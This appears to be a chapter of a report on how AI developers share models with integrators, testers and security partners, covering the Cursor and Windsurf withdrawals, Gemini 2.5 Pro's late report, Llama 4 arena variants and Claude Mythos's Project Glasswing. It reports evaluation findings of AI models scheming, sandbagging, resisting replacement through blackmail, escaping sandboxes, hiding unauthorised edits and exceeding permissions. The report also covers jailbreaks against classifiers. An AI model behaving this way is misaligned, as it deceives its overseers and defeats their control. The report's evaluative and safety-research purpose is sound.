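An integrator can also lose a model altogether. Windsurf and Cursor are programming tools that let users write software with models from several developers. In June 2025 Anthropic reportedly cut most of Windsurf's capacity for Claude models at short notice, amid rumors that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. A developer has a commercial reason not to supply a product that its main rival is about to own. The cut made Windsurf worse for its users, who had no part in the deal.

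Anthropic's standard terms would give a company in Windsurf's position limited protection. Anthropic must now give thirty days' notice to end a contract without a particular reason. It can suspend access sooner on certain grounds, such as an attack on the service, a breach of its rules or a material increase in the cost of supplying the customer. A takeover by a rival is not one of these grounds, although Anthropic forbids customers to use its service to build a competing product. But Anthropic supplies the service "as available", so a customer that hasn't negotiated guaranteed capacity can keep its contract and still be able to serve far fewer users. Windsurf may have had its own agreement with different terms.

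OpenAI's decision about Cursor is easier to follow because the company published its reasons. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that the price was $60 billion in shares and that SpaceX completed the purchase in August. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent, a program that writes and edits software with little supervision, to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. SpaceX and Cursor had already spent some months training a model together.

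On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to shut off access on 12 November, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* added that Cursor could choose an earlier date. OpenAI would not give Cursor any future models in the meantime, including Astra, so Cursor immediately lost the prospect of offering a new model that its rivals might have.

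OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. But it praised the Cursor team, which it had worked with for nearly four years, and did not accuse Cursor of anything.

The worry is plausible. OpenAI's standard agreement forbids customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, and Cursor's new owner was developing one with Cursor's help. A breach would be hard to detect in the traffic of a large programming tool, where requests for code are normal. But OpenAI also gains as a competitor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex and makes access to models a competitive tool.

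IDC also notes that programmers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify each customer to OpenAI. This slightly weakens the safety argument, since OpenAI's models would still serve people working in a SpaceX product. But OpenAI would have a separate contract with each of those customers, could cut one off without affecting the rest, and would no longer depend on SpaceX to enforce its rules. The arrangement fits both the safety motive and the commercial one, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

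Cursor's special contract protected it less in one respect than OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 would have. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI could end a contract early mainly if the customer failed to correct a serious breach or became insolvent. A customer could also transfer its contract, on thirty days' notice, to a company that bought substantially all of its business. Cursor's contract instead let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, so Cursor's founders could not sell the company without putting part of its product at risk. OpenAI says it usually makes special contracts with large partners so that it can enforce its terms and keep the product safe at scale.

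An integrator can reduce this dependence by offering models from several developers, as Cursor does, and by keeping a finished model ready as a substitute. It can also ask for a longer notice period, or for the right to keep using the current model for a fixed time after a sale. These precautions work less well for early access, because its appeal is a model that nobody else can supply.

### Whether dependent integrators report faults

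One objection to this dependence is that integrators may keep quiet about a model's faults, as testers may when they hope to get the next model. The usual reply is that faults cost the integrator money. If a coding tool deletes users' files, the users blame the tool, so the integrator wants the developer to fix the model quickly.

The reply is convincing for faults that annoy paying customers, as long as the integrator reports them privately. It is weaker when the faults harm other people. For example, an integrator might notice that a preview is unusually good at helping people break into computers. Its customers may not mind. Reporting the problem could protect people who aren't its customers, but it might also lead the developer to delay or restrict the model, and the integrator would then lose a product it had already built. An integrator with several suppliers may also avoid the fault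 by quietly switching to another model, which leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

The contracts do little to change these incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to report promptly if someone breaks into their accounts, but their main agreements don't require customers to report a dangerous fault in a model. An integrator that disclosed such a fault publicly would have to consider the confidentiality clause, and might worry about being left out of the next preview.

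The Windsurf and Cursor cases are weak evidence that developers punish complaints, because both disputes were about who would own the integrator, and neither company seems to have lost access for criticising a model. The cases do show that a developer can withdraw a model from an integrator even after years of working together. An integrator can take that risk into account even if it has never seen anyone punished for complaining. A developer that wanted franker reports could add to its preview terms a duty to report serious faults and a promise not to reduce an integrator's access for reporting them.

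## Testing unfinished versions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4

Integrators and testers can only report faults in the version they have, and the developer may change it before most people use the model. Three releases in the spring of 2025 show why this matters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before publishing a report on its tests of the model. Outside evaluators examined a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic then changed. Meta advertised a score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from a different variant than the one it released.

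### Gemini 2.5 Pro: public use before a published report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card (Google's term for what other developers call a system card). TIME reported that within days Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, explained the delay to TechCrunch. She said Google used experimental releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She added that Google would publish the model card, with the results of tests it had already run, when the model was ready for production.

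This reason is fair for a small trial, because a report on a version that will change within weeks soon goes out of date, but a release to hundreds of millions of people is hardly limited. If the tests were complete, Google could also have published a short account of them in March, labeled as applying to the experimental version.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of particular tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in hacking and some other areas, but not to a dangerous level. The document also mentioned outside testers for the first time,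 without naming them.

The dispute resumed on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. The letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), accused Google of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, including a promise to disclose "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in its tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) lists the signatories' demands: that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their work.

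Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and others had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March. The institute's findings could therefore have improved later versions but could not have affected the decision to give the public access.

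Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments is less clear than the letter suggests. They call for independent evaluators "as appropriate", and the words "if at all" allow a company to report that no outsider took part. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because Google took five months to name any testers. Its rivals were not clearly better. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

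### Claude Opus 4: advice about an early snapshot

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a full system card, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with the late or missing reports of Google and OpenAI. The card includes a harsh assessment by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them. Anthropic had hired Apollo to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage.

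Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and was much more prone to scheming, or covertly working against its developers' intentions. In the tests, it tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. It could perform badly on purpose if it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

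Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, and found it less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and traced most of it to the snapshot being too obedient to the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before any user writes to it. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally omitted from training the only dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, and also made several other changes because it did not think the omission explained everything.

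The changes had a large effect on the results of at least one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham treatments. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

However, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It relied mainly on similar scenarios it ran with an automated auditor, an AI agent that plays the user, writes system prompts and invents tools the model could misuse. Anthropic concluded from these scenarios that the final model would behave about as well as other models already in use.

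That conclusion is plausible because the diagnosis fits what Apollo saw, but it is weaker evidence than a second round of testing by Apollo would have been. Anthropic was judging its own repair. Also, when a model obeys almost any instruction to scheme, testers can't easily tell whether anything else would also lead it to scheme. Apollo would have had a better chance of finding out by testing again after the repair.

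Anthropic's card also shows that some faults were not fully fixed before release. If Opus 4 believed it had already escaped from Anthropic's computers, it would usually continue the escape. Anthropic added specific training against this only very late, so the behaviour largely remained. Anthropic was not alarmed, because the model rarely began an escape and the company's security should have stopped one.

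Other faults almost entirely disappeared before release. One early version sometimes acted as if it worked for Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company. The name came from a published experiment on deceptive AI. The training data included about 150,000 transcripts of that experiment, without the instructions that explained the fictional scenario.

The timing of an evaluator's access matters as well as its length. Apollo saw Opus 4 early enough for Anthropic to act on its findings, but those findings did not describe the released model. The UK institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro too late to influence its release. A developer could avoid both problems by giving evaluators an early snapshot and then enough time with the release candidate to repeat the tests that produced the most worrying results. That means leaving the release candidate unchanged for days or weeks, which puts the developer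 at a disadvantage when rivals are about to launch. Publishing the dates of each test, as the parliamentarians asked, would at least let readers see which version an evaluator had examined.

Apollo also could not stop a release. It advised Anthropic, which made the decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published policies for managing severe risks against 65 criteria. They found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Most of the policies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, although finding such risks is one of the main reasons to bring in outsiders. The scores measure the companies' written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

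Apollo's warning about internal use seems to matter more now that developers' own staff rely heavily on new models. Anthropic did review Mythos before letting its employees use it.

### Llama 4 Maverick: the ranked variant and the released one

A company can also change a version for commercial reasons between a public test and the release. LMArena, now called Arena, runs a widely followed ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into scores using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. Beating a strong model earns more credit than beating a weak one, so two models can be compared even if they have never been paired.

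When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model seemed to rank second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported that rank in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction noting that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the Maverick it had released.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes with the questions and answers. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

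Maverick turned out to be one of many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It also counted the unannounced models in about 5,800 contests randomly sampled between January and March 2025, and found 27 from Meta and 10 from Google. A separate ranking for models that interpret images contained another 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. LMArena let developers test such variants privately and did not require them to publish every score.

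Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is. Each score is the model's true strength plus some luck, because a limited number of visitors vote on it. The variant with the highest score probably had good luck, so its score will be too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. On the usual scale, a 17-point gap means that the higher model should win about 52 per cent of contests against the lower, so a small chance difference moved the model several places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

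These experiments were small, but we can extend the first with simple arithmetic. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with the same margin of error and published only the best score, that score would be about 20 points too high on average. The developer would gain more if the variants differed, because it could also choose the style that voters liked best.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They disclosed this, and began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than they expected. Their stake in the ranking is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't explain why two identical models received different scores.

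LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says LMArena would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and argues that the bias from choosing the best score "vanishes rapidly" as new visitors vote. The Decoder quotes a further defence, that if private testing helps developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

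The argument about new votes is right about luck, provided that LMArena gives enough weight to votes cast after the developer has made its choice. But new votes will not remove a real difference in style. The chatty Maverick probably did please voters, and more votes might have confirmed its rank. That would have been good for Meta's customers if Meta had given them the same model.

Arena's later rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, require a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests early is identical to the one it will release, and to make the model public within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model differs or comes late, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version. The written promise is useful because outsiders often can't inspect a model that runs on its developer's computers. For the same reason, Arena may find it hard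 to detect a small difference between the two versions.

Anthropic also compared the scores of several versions, but to decide which safeguards Opus 4 needed. It compiled the results of every snapshot on tests of dangerous abilities, then considered the abilities of the release candidates and the trend during training. Counting the early snapshots could make Anthropic more cautious than the released model required, whereas publishing only the best score in a quality ranking biases the result in the developer's favour.

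### Unnamed models on public platforms

Visitors to LMArena who voted on Meta's variants were using unreleased models, though they had not applied for access and did not know whose models they were. Hiding the developer's name helps prevent people from favoring a model because they like the company, but it also lets the developer try many versions without drawing attention to the failures.

The developer gets the visitors' questions as well as their votes. If it runs the model on its own service, it receives every question that LMArena sends there. Singh and colleagues found that their share of the questions rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three. To test the effect of such data, they trained versions of one model on different mixtures. Raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test built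 from similar questions, but helped little on other tasks. Visitors who thought they were judging models were therefore also supplying data that could improve a model's ranking more than its general usefulness.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers, has offered unreleased models more openly. In April 2025 it listed a free model called Quasar Alpha without naming its developer, and warned users that their prompts and the model's answers would be logged. The model turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Unlike the people in India who talked to GPT-4 in Bing, users knew they were taking part in a trial. But they didn't know which company had developed the model, so they couldn't judge the risk of sharing a document with that company.

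Nolan reported that OpenAI had announced it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. People outside the company had helped test the model before its release, but they had no report of what OpenAI's own safety tests had found.

### How much a trial without failures can prove

Even if a developer avoids all these problems and gives partners the exact model it will release, they could use it thousands of times without seeing a kind of failure that is common enough to matter after release.

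If the failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that one session goes well is 1 − p. The chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians usually ask when this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to p = 3/n. So after n clean sessions, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

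Anthropic collected 414 transcripts of the final Opus 4 with its automated auditor. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, its rate in sessions of that kind could still be as high as 1 in 138. With 20,000 sessions without the behaviour, the limit falls to 1 in 6,667. At that rate, 100 million sessions of the same kind would produce 15,000 failures. The trial can't rule that out, though the true number may be far lower or even zero.

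The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, which is usually untrue of partners' sessions. If 40 companies each run 500 sessions, each company will tend to repeat similar tasks with similar instructions, so its five-hundredth session adds less information than its first. Even if the correlation between sessions at the same company is only 0.01, the usual correction makes the 20,000 sessions equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones. The limit then rises to roughly 1 in 1,100, or 90,000 failures in 100 million sessions.

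It also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If partners notice and report only one in ten failures, 20,000 sessions without a report provide only as much evidence as 2,000 fully checked ones, and the limit becomes 150,000 failures. In Microsoft's trial of Bing in India, for example, a user's public complaint went unnoticed.

### What chosen partners miss and what they find

A larger trial would reduce these limits, but it would not make partners' use resemble the public's. A bank's programmers rarely try to buy drugs, ask for help in a mental health crisis or try to make a chatbot insult them. If one public session in 1,000 comes from someone who wants to do harm, 100 million sessions would include 100,000 of these. A trial with none of them provides no direct evidence about how the model would respond, whether it has 20,000 sessions or two million.

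Anthropic reviewed how its staff and outside pilot users had used Claude Opus 4 and found no sign of hidden or acutely dangerous goals. Apollo tested the model with instructions designed to invite deception, and found so much deception that it advised against deployment. The pilot users may have had a different snapshot, but the different uses alone could explain much of the contrast. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only other option was to accept being replaced, and did not think the behaviour occurred in ordinary use. The blackmail rate, like a pilot without incidents, is evidence of how the model behaves on the particular tasks it was given.

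Partners are better at finding common faults. If a fault affects one session in 100, about 300 independent sessions give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A company that uses the model for its daily work may run more sessions than that in a morning.

They also give it longer tasks than most laboratory tests do. If a programming agent makes a damaging mistake once in 500 steps, a ten-step test will reveal the mistake only about 2 per cent of the time, but a 300-step job will go wrong about 45 per cent of the time. A short test could also easily miss Opus 4's tendency to tidy up a large part of the surrounding code when asked for one specific change, but an engineer who has to review the extra changes will soon complain about them.

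Partners also quickly find harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 refused only 0.07 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, but an average over tens of thousands of prepared questions can hide a much higher rate in one profession. For example, safeguards may block a security team that asks how an attacker could exploit the team's own software. The team has good reason to report the block, because it knows the request is legitimate and can't finish its work until the developer fixes the problem.

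When a developer fixes problems that partners find, it creates a new version of the model, and the earlier sessions become weaker evidence. If a developer changes the model after 15,000 of 20,000 clean sessions, only the last 5,000 directly test the version it will release, and the limit rises from 1 in 6,667 to 1 in 1,667. The developer can recover some of the lost evidence by rerunning the partners' earlier tasks on the new version, if their contracts allow it to keep those tasks. This works best for short questions. In a long task, the new model may take a different step early on, and the recorded replies from the user and other software will then no longer fit.

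## Claude Mythos Preview: access for chosen organisations

The first outside users of Claude Mythos, like the testers of Claude Opus 4, had versions that Anthropic later changed. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that "external pilot users" had received versions from before some of its most effective safety training. These users were probably among the early access customers whose existence was revealed by the leak of 26 March. Within eight months Anthropic turned this small trial into a standing system with application forms, three tiers of access and a public price. Anthropic chose the members throughout, increasingly in consultation with the US government.

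### Tests before partners got the model

Anthropic was worried enough about the model's abilities that, for the first time, it reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting employees use it widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic still saw some alarming behaviour afterwards. In one test, a simulated user told a version already in internal use to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher running the test. The model did so and then, unprompted, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic saw no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

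METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, examined the model before release. Other outside testers, including government bodies, assessed its abilities in hacking, weapons and manipulation, and the risk of people losing control of it. One group had an early snapshot of the model attack simulated computer networks. It completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had managed, but the network had no active defences. The snapshot failed against a simulated industrial control system and did not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running risky software. The testers capped how much text the model could process, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

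Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in one of Anthropic's own tests, but almost every success used the same two flaws. Anthropic gave the model 50 kinds of crash from an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences missing, and 250 attempts to turn a crash into a working attack. In earlier trials the previous model, Opus 4.6, had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

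Anthropic kept the model off general sale largely because of these abilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction, so Anthropic could decide when to end it.

### What Project Glasswing offered and allowed

On 7 April Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive security work. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name but described as building or maintaining critical software infrastructure. It published no procedure for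 applying, except that maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) could ask for access through an existing scheme.

The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the code, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

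Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations had shared them equally. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they went towards its own product, and they let future customers build their security work around the model.

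Anthropic monitored how Glasswing partners used the model but blocked nothing automatically, so that trusted defenders could make use of it. It used probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to sort risky use into three groups. The first is activity that is almost never harmless, such as writing a computer worm. The second is sometimes legitimate but could do great damage, such as developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw). The third is common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic's usage policy still applied to partners, and it classed the first group as prohibited. In a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second.

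This arrangement depended heavily on vetting, because cutting off a partner that misused the model would not take back the answers it had already received. But vetting does not stop people who bypass it, as some did when they reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

### How many flaws partners found and repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's progress report of that date, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

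Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000. It combines what partners reported about their own software, and Anthropic withheld the details because attackers could use them before the partners finished their repairs. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and published much more about that work. The table gives Anthropic's figures for 22 May.

| Stage of the open-source scan | Flaws rated high or critical |
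|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by one of six security firms or, in a few cases, by Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

The assessments are the best evidence that the model works, because independent firms did most of them. Of all the flaws assessed, about nine in ten were real, but 28 per cent were real and less serious than the model had estimated, so its severity ratings need checking. Anthropic projected that the full list contained nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming that unassessed flaws were as likely to be real as the assessed ones.

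Few of the reported flaws had a patch at that point, partly because Anthropic had only recently reported many of them. By custom, someone who discovers a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it so that the maintainer can fix it first. Anthropic also said it had probably missed some patches, since maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it. But many maintainers, who are often volunteers, were overwhelmed. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

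The backlog was still there in November. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 97, according to a copy of its public count preserved by Openwall (2026), a security project that hosts mailing lists. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, of which 629 had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but over that period Anthropic had reported more than six new flaws for each new patch.

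Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of those flaws after more than five months. The true share could be higher if maintainers made many unannounced repairs or if many early reports were duplicates. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic said it had lowered several totals in November after discovering many duplicate findings.

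VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, took a harsher view after examining Anthropic's public ledger about five months into Glasswing. It found that only 202 of 26,153 claimed findings, or 0.8 per cent, had been fixed, and that Anthropic had withdrawn 245. The percentage is accurate but a little unfair, because most of the findings were unconfirmed and no maintainer had heard about them. Of the roughly 2,300 that the ledger listed as reported or fixed, about 9 per cent had a fix.

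The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), said there was "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it. Anthropic has partly addressed this by releasing cryptographic hashes for many unpublished flaws. Each hash is a short code calculated from the full report on a flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it released the hash and has not altered it since. It doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or provide any information about flaws that partners found in their own products.

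The number of patches is also a poor measure of benefit. One repaired flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, and could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Repairing it may have protected more people than a hundred minor patches. Nobody has estimated how many attacks Glasswing prevented, and a credible estimate would be hard to make because it depends on what attackers would otherwise have found.

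Results from a weaker model suggest that lack of access to Mythos was often not the main obstacle to fixing flaws. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product then based on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws. They were repairing their own code and could act at once, while a finding in an open-source project had to wait for verification and then for a busy maintainer. The flaws they patched may also have been less serious. But an open-source project with no one free to write patches gains little from better bug-finding, and money for maintainers may protect its users more than wider access to Mythos would.

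### From 50 organisations to about 200

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, few of which were in the first group. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Anthropic's clearest criterion so far, which was that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

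Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing would have reached about one in a thousand of them, even if there were only 200,000. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. An organisation still waiting for access in December might therefore face attackers with tools comparable to Mythos.

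### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic made the same kind of capability generally available with Claude Fable 5. The same day, it launched Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two are versions of the same model with different classifiers, which are separate AI systems that examine requests and can stop the model from answering.

When a Fable user asks about hacking, a classifier detects the request and passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets that model's answer and a notice of the switch. Anthropic also applied this to most questions in biology and chemistry, and to suspected attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. It set the classifiers to be cautious, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but more than 95 per cent of sessions had no switch. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for partners using Mythos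 5. It planned to lift the biology safeguards, but not the cybersecurity ones, for selected biology researchers.

This approach lets a developer restrict a few abilities while selling the rest, so customers doing unrelated work, such as accountants, don't have to wait for a security problem to be resolved. It works only if users can't get around the classifiers. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute had only a short time to test the safeguards but made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such methods and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them.

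Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, seven days before the release, Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the Glasswing expansion that it had "yet to develop" safeguards robust enough for general access. The work may have been nearly complete by then, with only the last tests to come. But Anthropic had not said beforehand which tests the safeguards must pass, so nobody else could tell what had changed in those seven days.

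Anthropic cut the price to $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. It also began keeping customers' prompts and the responses from models of this class for 30 days, even on other companies' cloud platforms. Some attacks are spread over many requests that look harmless, and Anthropic can detect them only by looking back at earlier requests. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log each time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

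A US export directive interrupted access to both models in June. Anthropic later restored access and, on 21 August, opened another route to Mythos 5. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argued that the greatest risk comes from people who can give the model their own instructions. A product can instead run Mythos in the background for one task and return only the result, such as a suggested patch. Large business customers could now use Mythos 5 to scan their code through Claude Security, and a person had to approve each patch. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, because there were too few people to make repairs.

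Versions 5.1 and 5.2 kept the same division. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it cut the price again, to $8 and $40, less than a third of the Mythos Preview price. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measurements, Fable's classifiers blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than in version 5.1. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release.

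Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But both new models' output expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

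### Applying for access

Until October, an organisation could get Mythos only if Anthropic admitted it to Glasswing or a similar small group. Anthropic's existing Cyber Verification Program gave security professionals its less powerful models with fewer safeguards. On 6 October, Anthropic extended this programme to Mythos and divided it into three tiers. The table summarises the rules that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out after the release of Mythos 5.2.

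| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
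| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants must prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. The protections become stricter with each tier. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one can instead supply its business registration, public details of its services, proof that at least two of its testers hold certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Approval covers only a firm's own systems, so the firm must apply again before using Mythos for its clients.

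An October edition of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists factors that might lead Anthropic to refuse an applicant: the nature of its work, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, and whether its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. Anthropic also considers the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. This may count against even trustworthy firms in countries whose governments can demand access.

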